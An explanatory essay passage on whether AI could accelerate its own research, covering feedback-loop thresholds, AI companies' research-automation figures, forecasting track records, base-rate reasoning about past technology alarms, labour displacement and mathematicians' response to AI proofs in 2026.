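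Growth becomes explosive in their model if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of this condition, the loops' strengths must add up to more than 1. For example, the software loop might have a strength of 0.6, the loop in which AI revenue pays for more training computers and data might have 0.3, and the loop in which it pays for more computers for research might have 0.2. Each would fade alone, but the total is 1.1, so growth accelerates.

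In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

The six-year figure deserves caution because Ord's argument applies especially to hardware, which takes years to build. These loops could make growth much faster, but they are therefore unlikely to meet his condition for a singularity. Politics can also slow them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

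### What AI companies have measured

AI systems already do a great deal of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites, as one example, CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than discovering one, but a researcher has to be able to do it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

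OpenAI has published similar figures. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, its AI agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a member of its research staff. The company also reported an increase in experiments and said staff were giving agents more complex tasks. The agents still have clear weaknesses. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

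*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes opposite interpretations of such evidence. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see researchers using a new tool in the ordinary way. Both interpretations fit the figures, because neither the hours that agents run nor the tasks they finish measure the returns ratio.

To estimate the ratio, researchers need to know how much software quality improves for a given increase in research effort. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% shows that AI does more of the work with little supervision, but not how much more research the company completes or how much its next model improves as a result. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and may choose differently as agents improve. An agent's working day may be worth much more or much less than a person's. Li and colleagues note OpenAI's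 warning that its researchers had more computing power over the same period and that human guidance remained important.

Cunningham and colleagues list what companies would have to publish instead. The most important items are how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend running these AI systems.

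They still make a rough calculation with what is available. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year, which makes the returns ratio 1. They also estimate how much a more efficient algorithm raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under these assumptions, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

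The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises productivity by about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

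But the gain could have sped up recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it was 19% a point, which is above the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the last eight points would again be 9% a point.

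## Does faster change make the future harder to predict?

Speed alone does not make change unpredictable. A dropped stone falls faster and faster, yet anyone who knows the height can calculate when it will land. Suppose AI research does speed itself up, so that one year brings what ten used to. Vinge thought people would then be unable to foresee what came next. Whether faster technological change is harder to predict depends on what someone wants to know: when an advance will come, what it will be, or how to make sense of the result.

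### Popper's argument applies at any speed

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict what they will discover, whether knowledge grows quickly or slowly. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows laws that reveal its next stages. As the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains, Popper reasoned in his preface that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict that growth. He concluded that people cannot predict the course of history and that any theory that promises to do so must fail.

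The argument depends on Popper's claim that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, someone who could have explained in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have invented it. In 1982 Popper also published a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

Karl Popper did not reject all forecasting. An economist can still predict that a housing shortage will follow if rents are capped, because that forecast is conditional. Astronomers can go further and give the dates of eclipses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought they could do this only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human society is neither.

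The argument is convincing about the details of a discovery but weaker about its general type. Research depends on budgets, tools and known problems, so people can often tell which fields are likely to produce something new, though they can't describe it in advance. Fisher and Severini note a similar limit for AI, where even someone who understands today's systems in detail cannot determine what a future general intelligence would be like.

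If Popper is right, people have never been able to foresee new knowledge, and a technological singularity would not change that. Acceleration only brings more surprises in a given period. Suppose unforeseeable discoveries come at random, one every 20 years on average. A ten-year plan then has a 61% chance of meeting none. If they come every two years instead, a ten-year plan has less than a 1% chance, but a one-year plan still has 61%. People can still plan with the same confidence, but only a tenth as far ahead. That is a serious loss for anything they can't hurry, such as building a power station or educating a child.

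### Predictable trends without predictable inventions

Popper also warned that a trend is not a law, because it can stop when the conditions behind it change. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past cost trends predict later costs. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the previous six years of data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

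Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. A shock has a lasting effect, because the next year's change starts from wherever the cost has ended up. Errors therefore build up over time:

average squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. With m at 5, the typical error is 1.1 times K after one year, 5.5 times K after ten and 10 times K after twenty. With m at 30, the twenty-year error falls to 5.8 times K.

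Actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless.

The test makes technological change look somewhat more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would go on improving. They also measured only costs, which are easier to track than usefulness.

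Even so, the results show that people can predict a rate of improvement without knowing how engineers will achieve it. The price of solar panels had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. From that record, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Smaller errors in dates, larger errors in levels

Faster progress makes some forecasts more accurate in calendar time. Suppose a forecaster thinks a machine needs a certain amount of computing power to do a job, but it turns out to need eight times as much, which is three more doublings. The machine arrives six years late if computing power doubles every two years, but only nine months late if it doubles every three months.

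Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, which could cancel this advantage. Farmer and Lafond found that the typical yearly shock is about three-quarters of the rate of improvement, plus a small constant. The table applies this relationship and their basic error formula to two imaginary technologies, each forecast from 15 past yearly changes.

| | Slow technology | Fast technology |
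|---|---|---|
| Time for the cost to halve | 7 years | 17 months |
| Expected time for an eightfold fall | 21 years | 4 years |
| Typical error in that date | 7 years | 2 years |
| Typical error in the cost ten years ahead | 1.5-fold | 5-fold |

The date of the eightfold fall in cost is easier to predict for the fast technology, but its cost in ten years is harder to predict. Faster change therefore makes it easier to predict when a machine will reach a given level but harder to plan for a given year, which is what governments and schools usually have to do.

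These figures assume a steady average pace. If the pace increases, errors in the level can become very large. Suppose a forecaster expects an ability to double every seven months, but it doubles every three. After two years the forecast is an 11-fold gain and the real gain is 256-fold. The error in the date is smaller, since the ability reaches the forecast level after ten months instead of 24. A trend can also end, as von Foerster's population curve did, and then the date can be wrong by any amount.

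### How well people have foreseen inventions

Kurzweil's predictions are a good test because he made many and gave them dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct.

Independent scorers judged Kurzweil's predictions more harshly. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009, and their verdicts were split about evenly between right and wrong. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 predictions and rated more than half strongly wrong. For example, Kurzweil had expected that by 2019 paper books would be rare and most learning would take place with simulated teachers. Both predictions were too early, and scoring by deadline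 marks a prediction wrong even if it comes true later.

Part of the gap between 86% and about half comes from the scoring. A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the report on 2009, points out that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. They may also have disagreed about whether "people do X" means most people or only some. If each prediction has four separate parts and 70% of the parts come true, scoring each part gives 70%, while requiring all four to be right gives 24%. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science writer John Rennie also found the predictions hard to score. These scoring problems make any single percentage unreliable, but Armstrong's volunteers used similar methods for both years, so the decline in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 is probably real.

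The decline shows that forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, which would be true at any speed of change. Comparing fields helps test the effect of speed. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had experts score the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. But in computing and communications, the fields that had changed fastest, they judged about 80% correct, and no other field reached 50%. Albright attributed the higher accuracy in these fields to the long, steady improvement in chips and related technologies.

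This is good evidence against the idea that fast change always makes inventions harder to foresee. But it is only one list, and computing differed from other fields in more than speed. A forecaster who knew that chips would get much cheaper could work out that people would put computers in many more places, but no similar trend helped forecasters predict the next drug. Kurzweil could also rely on the trend in computing, but he often misjudged what people would do with computers. The content of future technology is easiest to predict where it follows directly from a steady trend, and hardest where it depends on an unknown discovery or on people's habits.

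### When will AI get there?

For decades, people who forecast AI mostly expected it too soon. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions and found that experts were generally overconfident. One came from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, whose organizers thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language.

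In the early 2020s, forecasters instead underestimated progress in AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests a year ahead. They expected 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics, but the best system scored 50.3%. On a broad exam of academic knowledge they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

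Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

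Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave it 24.6%. The most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

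The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025, which scores 0.95, and the specialists' 8.6% scores 0.84. Bad luck could explain one such miss more easily than several in the same direction, although these misses partly share a cause, since faster progress in language models raised many results at once.

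The forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. In the same tournament, they expected faster progress than occurred in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air. Progress in AI was speeding up, which is when we would expect forecasts based on older trends to fail.

It is unclear whether these errors have grown, because the forecasts cover different questions over different periods. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions of year-end scores on several AI benchmarks. The median forecasts were mostly close, and some were slightly too high, but the leading companies' revenue was nearly twice the forecast. The benchmark results suggest that forecasters can adjust to a faster pace once they have seen it. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts every month, but many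 of its questions concern 2030 and 2040, so most of the answers will take years to score.

Surveys of AI researchers show how much their forecasts have changed. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming science continued without major disruption. The table gives the year by which the chance of this reached 50% in the combined forecast.

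| Year of survey | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The predicted date barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about one year, after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers in 2016 also expected that AI would not be able to write a good high-school essay until about 2026, but chatbots could do so by 2023.

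These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should come no later than being able to do every task. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer about tasks. That gap is more than five times the shift between 2022 and 2023. Any single date is therefore unreliable, but the shift is still informative because the wording stayed the same.

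The record does not show that dates become unpredictable as change speeds up. When progress toward a specific, measurable ability accelerates unexpectedly, forecasts can be several years too late, as they were for the Olympiad. Once forecasters recognize the new pace, they should miss by fewer years. The date of general human-level AI is far less certain, largely because researchers don't agree on what would count and don't know what remains to be discovered.

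### Would people understand the result?

Vinge's strongest claim was that people could no more understand superhuman minds than a goldfish can understand people. In 1998 Robin Hanson, the economist who divides history into eras of growth, hosted an online discussion of Vinge's essay. Most critics in earlier debates had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but these participants mainly disputed the claim that the future after such a machine was unknowable.

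The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that creatures can predict some behaviour of minds far above their own. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large animals, including anyone trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches do well around people, and their instincts work as a crude but adequate model of human behaviour. But the same instincts gave insects no warning of insecticides.

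Hanson rejected the comparison with goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly about anything, not because people are too clever for it. People can think abstractly, and they have language, logic and a theory of computation that applies to many kinds of minds. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, with no point beyond which prediction suddenly fails. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive reply.

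Bostrom objected that if people could know nothing about life after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought they could know a good deal. Competing superhuman agents would have to follow some of the same economic logic as people. The first such machines would also get their goals from their makers, so anyone who knew those goals could predict roughly where events would lead. This second argument is weaker because it assumes that the makers succeed in giving a machine the goals they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might fail. He also accepted that someone who knew a machine's goal might still be unable to work out how best to achieve it.

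Physics and mathematics provide firmer knowledge of the future, because they can show what machines will be unable to do before anyone builds them. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, noted that even a superhuman mind almost certainly could not send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved, using only theory from the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. But such limits leave a vast range of futures possible, and Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about the politics or institutions of a world with superhuman minds.

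Economic limits are more useful for predicting everyday life. The philosopher Max More argued that a superhuman mind would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organizations, so its effects would spread gradually. Hanson added that economists had found no simple link between how fast people or machines think and how fast an economy grows. These arguments are persuasive about the first years after such minds appear, but they become weaker if the minds soon build their own factories and laboratories, as Vinge expected.

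During the discussion, Vinge settled on the milder claim that progress by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In *Singularity*, a message to the other participants, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge said he had come to find a tamer picture of superhuman minds more plausible, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim.

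The milder claim is reasonable, but no forecasting record can test it, because people have never dealt with minds that surpass them at everything. It also has little to do with acceleration, because a mind beyond human understanding would be just as baffling if engineers had taken a thousand years to build it.

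## What past alarms can and cannot show about the present one

People have doubted human abilities at many earlier turning points, and human life went on. Some supporters of the recurrence view conclude only that today's doubt is no sign of a coming break. Others conclude that the record makes a break unlikely, which is much harder to support.

### What an alarm is worth as evidence

A "break" here means that people permanently lose the ability, role or power of foresight they were worried about. Someone might give AI a 10% chance of causing a break, then notice that many informed people are worried. How much this should change the estimate depends on how often technologies that cause no break also worry many informed people.

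| Doubt appears before this share of real breaks | Doubt appears before this share of harmless technologies | Chance of a break, given doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10% |
| 95% | 80% | 12% |
| 95% | 20% | 35% |

In the first row, doubt is equally common in both cases, so the chance stays at 10%. If doubt returns with every major technology, it is evidence of neither danger nor safety. A better estimate requires looking at the technology itself.

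Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because collectors of past alarms have rarely counted the technologies that caused little alarm. Refrigerators and antibiotics, for example, changed daily life without causing much doubt about human abilities.

The table also treats all doubt alike. Specialists who have watched a machine do their own work have better evidence than parents who worry about the radio. Doubt as well founded as the specialists' should be rarer before harmless technologies, so it moves the calculation towards the last row.

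### Past alarms as a base rate

The stronger conclusion treats past alarms as a reference class, a set of comparable cases whose outcomes are a guide to the next one. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem:

chance of a break next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past alarms and s is the number that were followed by a break. If none were, s is 0 and the chance that a break follows the present alarm is 1 in n + 2.

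Laplace's rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the cases, every possible rate of breaks from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each alarm that passes makes the high rates less plausible, and 1/(n + 2) is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each is after n such alarms. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, which is generous to the people raising the alarm. A common alternative gives more weight at the start to rates near 0 and 100%. After ten alarms that passed, it gives a chance of 4.5%, compared with 8.3% under Laplace's rule.

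The estimated chance that the present alarm is right depends more on which past alarms are counted than on which rule is applied to them. Counting only the three great waves of fear about machines and jobs, in the early nineteenth century, the 1930s and the 1960s, gives 20%. Counting fifty scares from old newspapers, including the ones about comics and radio serials, gives about 2%. Most of those fifty scares had little to do with whether machines can replace people, so the larger sample makes the second figure look more scientific than it is.

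Laplace's rule also treats the cases as independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Past machines mostly failed to replace people for the same reason: they could do only a narrow range of tasks. Ten such failures are closer to one experiment repeated than to ten experiments. Statisticians who work with surveys have a formula for this problem:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Putting the effective number into Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how much difference the correlation makes.

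| Alarms that passed | Chance of a break if independent | With a correlation of 0.2 | With a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 2% | 15% | 25% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of alarms would provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, and the chance would never fall below 25%. More alarms therefore add little evidence unless they test something new.

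The chance of at least one break also grows with the number of future alarms. After ten independent alarms that passed without a break, Laplace's rule gives an 8% chance of a break at the next alarm and a 48% chance of at least one in the next ten.

### If nobody is left to count

If a technology killed everyone, or replaced people with minds that had no interest in human history, nobody would record it in a list of past alarms. Anyone who keeps such a list will therefore find that every alarm of this kind passed without the predicted disaster.

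If 1,000 worlds each go through ten alarms, and each alarm has a 1% chance of ending the record, about 904 worlds survive. If the chance is 30%, about 28 do. In either case, historians in every surviving world find ten alarms and no break.

Philosophers disagree about what the survivors can infer. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that an "anthropic shadow" hides the true rate of such disasters, since survivors could only have observed survival. The opposing view is that survival is evidence of lower risk. In this example survivors are 32 times as common at the lower risk, so being alive favours the lower risk by 32 to 1. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports this view. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though the prisoner could not have observed being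 killed.

The dispute affects few of the famous alarms. Historians would still be around to record mass unemployment or the defeat of a chess champion, so the record on those subjects is not biased in this way. This bias is a serious problem for nuclear war and superhuman AI, where a record without catastrophe is least reassuring.

### The odds against living at the most important time

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) makes a more general argument against thinking that one's own time is special. He disputes the philosopher Derek Parfit's 2011 claim that "we live during the hinge of history", which Parfit made on the grounds that the world had never changed so fast and people would soon have even greater powers. MacAskill measures the importance of a time by how much good someone could do with extra resources spent directly at that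 time.

MacAskill's main argument is that this century starts with low odds of being the most influential. If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries and each has the same chance, this century's chance is 1 in 10,000. Even if the evidence about AI is a hundred times as likely in the most influential century as in an ordinary one, it raises that chance to only about 1%. He also argues that people's ability to shape the long-run future has grown as they have learned more, so later generations will probably have more influence than this one.

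*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) criticizes both arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in the definition of influence. The assumption of equal chances is the easiest to attack. Early generations can determine the future for all later ones, for example by going extinct, so influence may be concentrated near the start. If the first twenty centuries of advanced technology share half the probability equally, each starts with a 2.5% chance, and the same evidence raises that to 72%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how someone spreads the starting odds over time, and history offers no way to check those odds.

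EA Forum's *hinge of history* lists, among other replies, a 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that every view of humanity's future makes the present look remarkable. Even if people took 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy, the twenty-first century would fall very near the beginning of a history billions of years long. Karnofsky also calculated that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for 8,200 years, there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. So the present rate of growth can last only for a short and unusual period, whether or not anything dramatic ends it.

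None of this bears directly on the acceleration view. AI could cause a break without making this the most influential time, and earlier ages had large breaks too. MacAskill's argument is a better reply to people who claim that everything depends on the next few decades.

### Whether the old alarms were false

Laplace's rule gives low figures only if the past alarms were not followed by a break, and some of them were. Historians estimate that Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by 1850. According to the historian Eric Hobsbawm, an average handloom weaver in Bolton earned 33 shillings a week in 1795, 14 in 1815 and about five and a half around 1830. Prices also fell after 1815, but by much less.

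American telephone operators had a similar experience a century later. Their job was one of the most common for young women in 1920, and over the next two decades AT&T replaced most of them with automatic exchanges. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross followed the women through census records. Ten years after a city's exchange became automatic, its former operators were more likely than similar women to be out of work or in a worse-paid job. Younger women who would once have become operators found other work, mostly in offices and restaurants. As with the weavers, whether the alarm counts as false depends on whether it was about the people already doing the job or those who would have done it later.

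About 41% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and under 2% did in 2000. Someone who warned in 1900 that machines would eliminate nearly all farm work would have been right. That warning seems like a false alarm today because few people want those jobs back. People who grow up after a great change judge past alarms by standards that the change helped to create.

Reclassifying even a few cases changes the estimate considerably. If two of ten past alarms count as breaks, such as the end of hand weaving as a trade and the end of human supremacy at board games, Laplace's rule gives 3 in 12, or 25%, instead of the 8% it gives when none do.

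### Where the new jobs came from

The best reason for optimism about work is that economists partly understand why earlier machines did not lead to mass unemployment. Much research on automation has treated human tasks as a fixed list from which machines keep removing items. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) point out that the list also grows, and they measured how much.

"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" traces new job titles through an index that the US Census Bureau keeps to sort people's answers into occupations. Comparing editions of the index from 1940 to 2018 shows when each title first appeared. "Airplane designer" was new in 1950, for example, and "mental-health counselor" in 1970. The paper then links the new titles to census records and the text of patents to distinguish inventions that did an occupation's tasks from those that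 made its products more useful.

*New Frontiers* estimates that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had kinds of jobs added since 1940. The figure is approximate because public census data count workers by broad occupation rather than by job title, and some new titles may be new names for old work. But even half that share would be too large to ignore when predicting how automation will affect employment.

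New work has also become less reliable as a remedy. Until about 1980 it appeared mainly in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations, but over the next four decades, before language models existed, it appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. *New Frontiers* also finds that automation reduced demand for labour more strongly in those decades than it had earlier, while the inventions that raise demand did not become more powerful.

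Bank tellers show that a job can survive one technology and later decline because of another. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in a typical American branch by about a third, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened around 40% more of them in cities. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) adds that bank employees, freed from counting cash all day, began to sell credit cards, loans and investments. The number of tellers therefore rose slightly between 1980 and 2010, and for years economists cited this as proof that fears of machines taking jobs were mistaken. Then customers moved to banking by phone, which made many branches unnecessary, and the number of tellers fell by roughly a third.

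### The working horse

New jobs save workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines can. Working horses are the standard example of what happens otherwise. In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that demand for human labour could fall as demand for horses did after the tractor arrived.

Steam power at first increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, and people needed horses to get the goods to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 21 million in 1900. An observer in 1900 who relied on that record would have concluded that engines create more work for horses than they destroy. By 1960 the number had fallen to about 3 million.

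Comparative advantage did not protect horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark notes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but after cars and tractors arrived, that wage no longer covered the animal's feed. Mokyr and colleagues similarly conceded that governments might have to supplement some people's wages.

Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own shares in the machines and vote to tax them, and they are customers as well as workers. These differences mean that people could live well even if their labour became nearly worthless, but they are much weaker evidence that labour will keep its value. The ability to learn new trades matters most for wages, but it protects them less if AI systems can learn those trades just as fast.

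### Players after defeat

Board games are the only field with a long record of what people do after machines have clearly surpassed them. The results are mostly encouraging. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to compare each move with the alternatives. The players' decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves were more often good.

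A natural experiment makes it unlikely that better programs and better play coincided by chance. *Computers and chess masters* reports that professionals serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The review also reports that decision quality rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off, and that younger players gained the most.

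The machines did not level off at the same point. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017 lost 89–11 a few months later to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games. So people learned from the programs but did not catch up. Some lost heart, including Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player could no longer be the best.

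Games may also be a poor guide to other work. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls them a rare example of machines changing how people solve problems. Professional players still earn a living because audiences want to watch people compete, whereas few customers care whether a person or a machine designed their bridge, as long as it is safe.

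### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians had their own moment of doubt in 2026, and it came very quickly. In February the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model with a genuinely new idea. The blogger did not disagree, but remarked that a few months earlier he would have said AI had yet to prove a new theorem.

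In September Hairer was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The declaration accepts that AI can solve major open problems in many fields. It objects that a solution used to be a sign of new understanding, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching to students. If AI companies produce true-or-false answers ever faster, the answers may come without the understanding. Hairer could have signed this and still consistently thought that AI lacked new ideas, but by then the signatories doubted that the profession was safe.

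In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), and produced about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Members of the Lean community independently confirmed the proof. A month earlier Terence Tao, another of the 25 medallists, had guessed that people and AI together would solve the problem around 2050.

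Three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, had meanwhile surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. They published the results in October. The table gives the main figures as reported by Romero (2026) in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

| Subject | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, since mid-July | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
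| Getting a permanent post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The survey measures mood at one moment, and Romero warns that feelings were changing by the week. It began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so unhappy people may have been more likely to answer. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, many of whom were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. On the other hand, the survey predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

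The medallists' worry about answers without understanding is a modern version of King Thamus's complaint that readers would seem wise without having learned anything. The effort to find a new measure of human worth also has a precedent. After Deep Blue, people decided that chess had never measured intelligence very well. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) now argues that mathematicians should care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgement and communication. This new measure is more than an excuse. William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the real product of mathematics was human understanding. The young researchers in the survey likewise ranked deep understanding and beauty above solving problems as reasons for choosing the subject.

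Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, put the recurrence view to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He predicted that their objections "will not age well". Mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before, from geometric construction to symbolic calculation and later to proofs that rely on computers. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects AI to be part of the same history.

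He is probably right that mathematicians will come to accept proofs that no individual has read in full. In his earlier examples, though, people still found the argument, even when a computer did the calculations or about a hundred authors shared the work. His history shows that standards of proof can change, but it contains no case in which mathematicians stopped finding the proofs themselves.

The evidence behind the doubt is also better than in most earlier episodes. The committee that wrote to President Johnson in 1964 was predicting what computers would do. The mathematicians of 2026 were reacting to what AI had already done, and some of the most accomplished of them conceded the point against their own interest. The doubt about whether humans will keep the top rank is much more like the one in Go after AlphaGo than the fears of the 1960s, and nobody has won back the top rank in Go.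 DeepTech reports that the German Mathematical Society rejects the comparison with board games because mathematics is not a closed system that training can exhaust. That is a good reason to expect that mathematics will never run out of problems, but it is not a good reason to expect that people will be the ones who solve them.

The future of mathematicians' jobs is less clear. The obvious candidate for new work is "proof digestion", turning a machine's proof into explanations, concepts and textbooks. More than half of those surveyed would rather leave the field than do only that. Some doubted that anyone would pay many young researchers to do it, and expected AI to take it over too. One respondent asked whether a university would rather spend $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral researcher or $2,000 on AI for a professor. Teaching should keep many posts open for some years. If those posts then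 disappear, today's students, like the weavers, will have been right to worry, even if mathematics itself flourishes.

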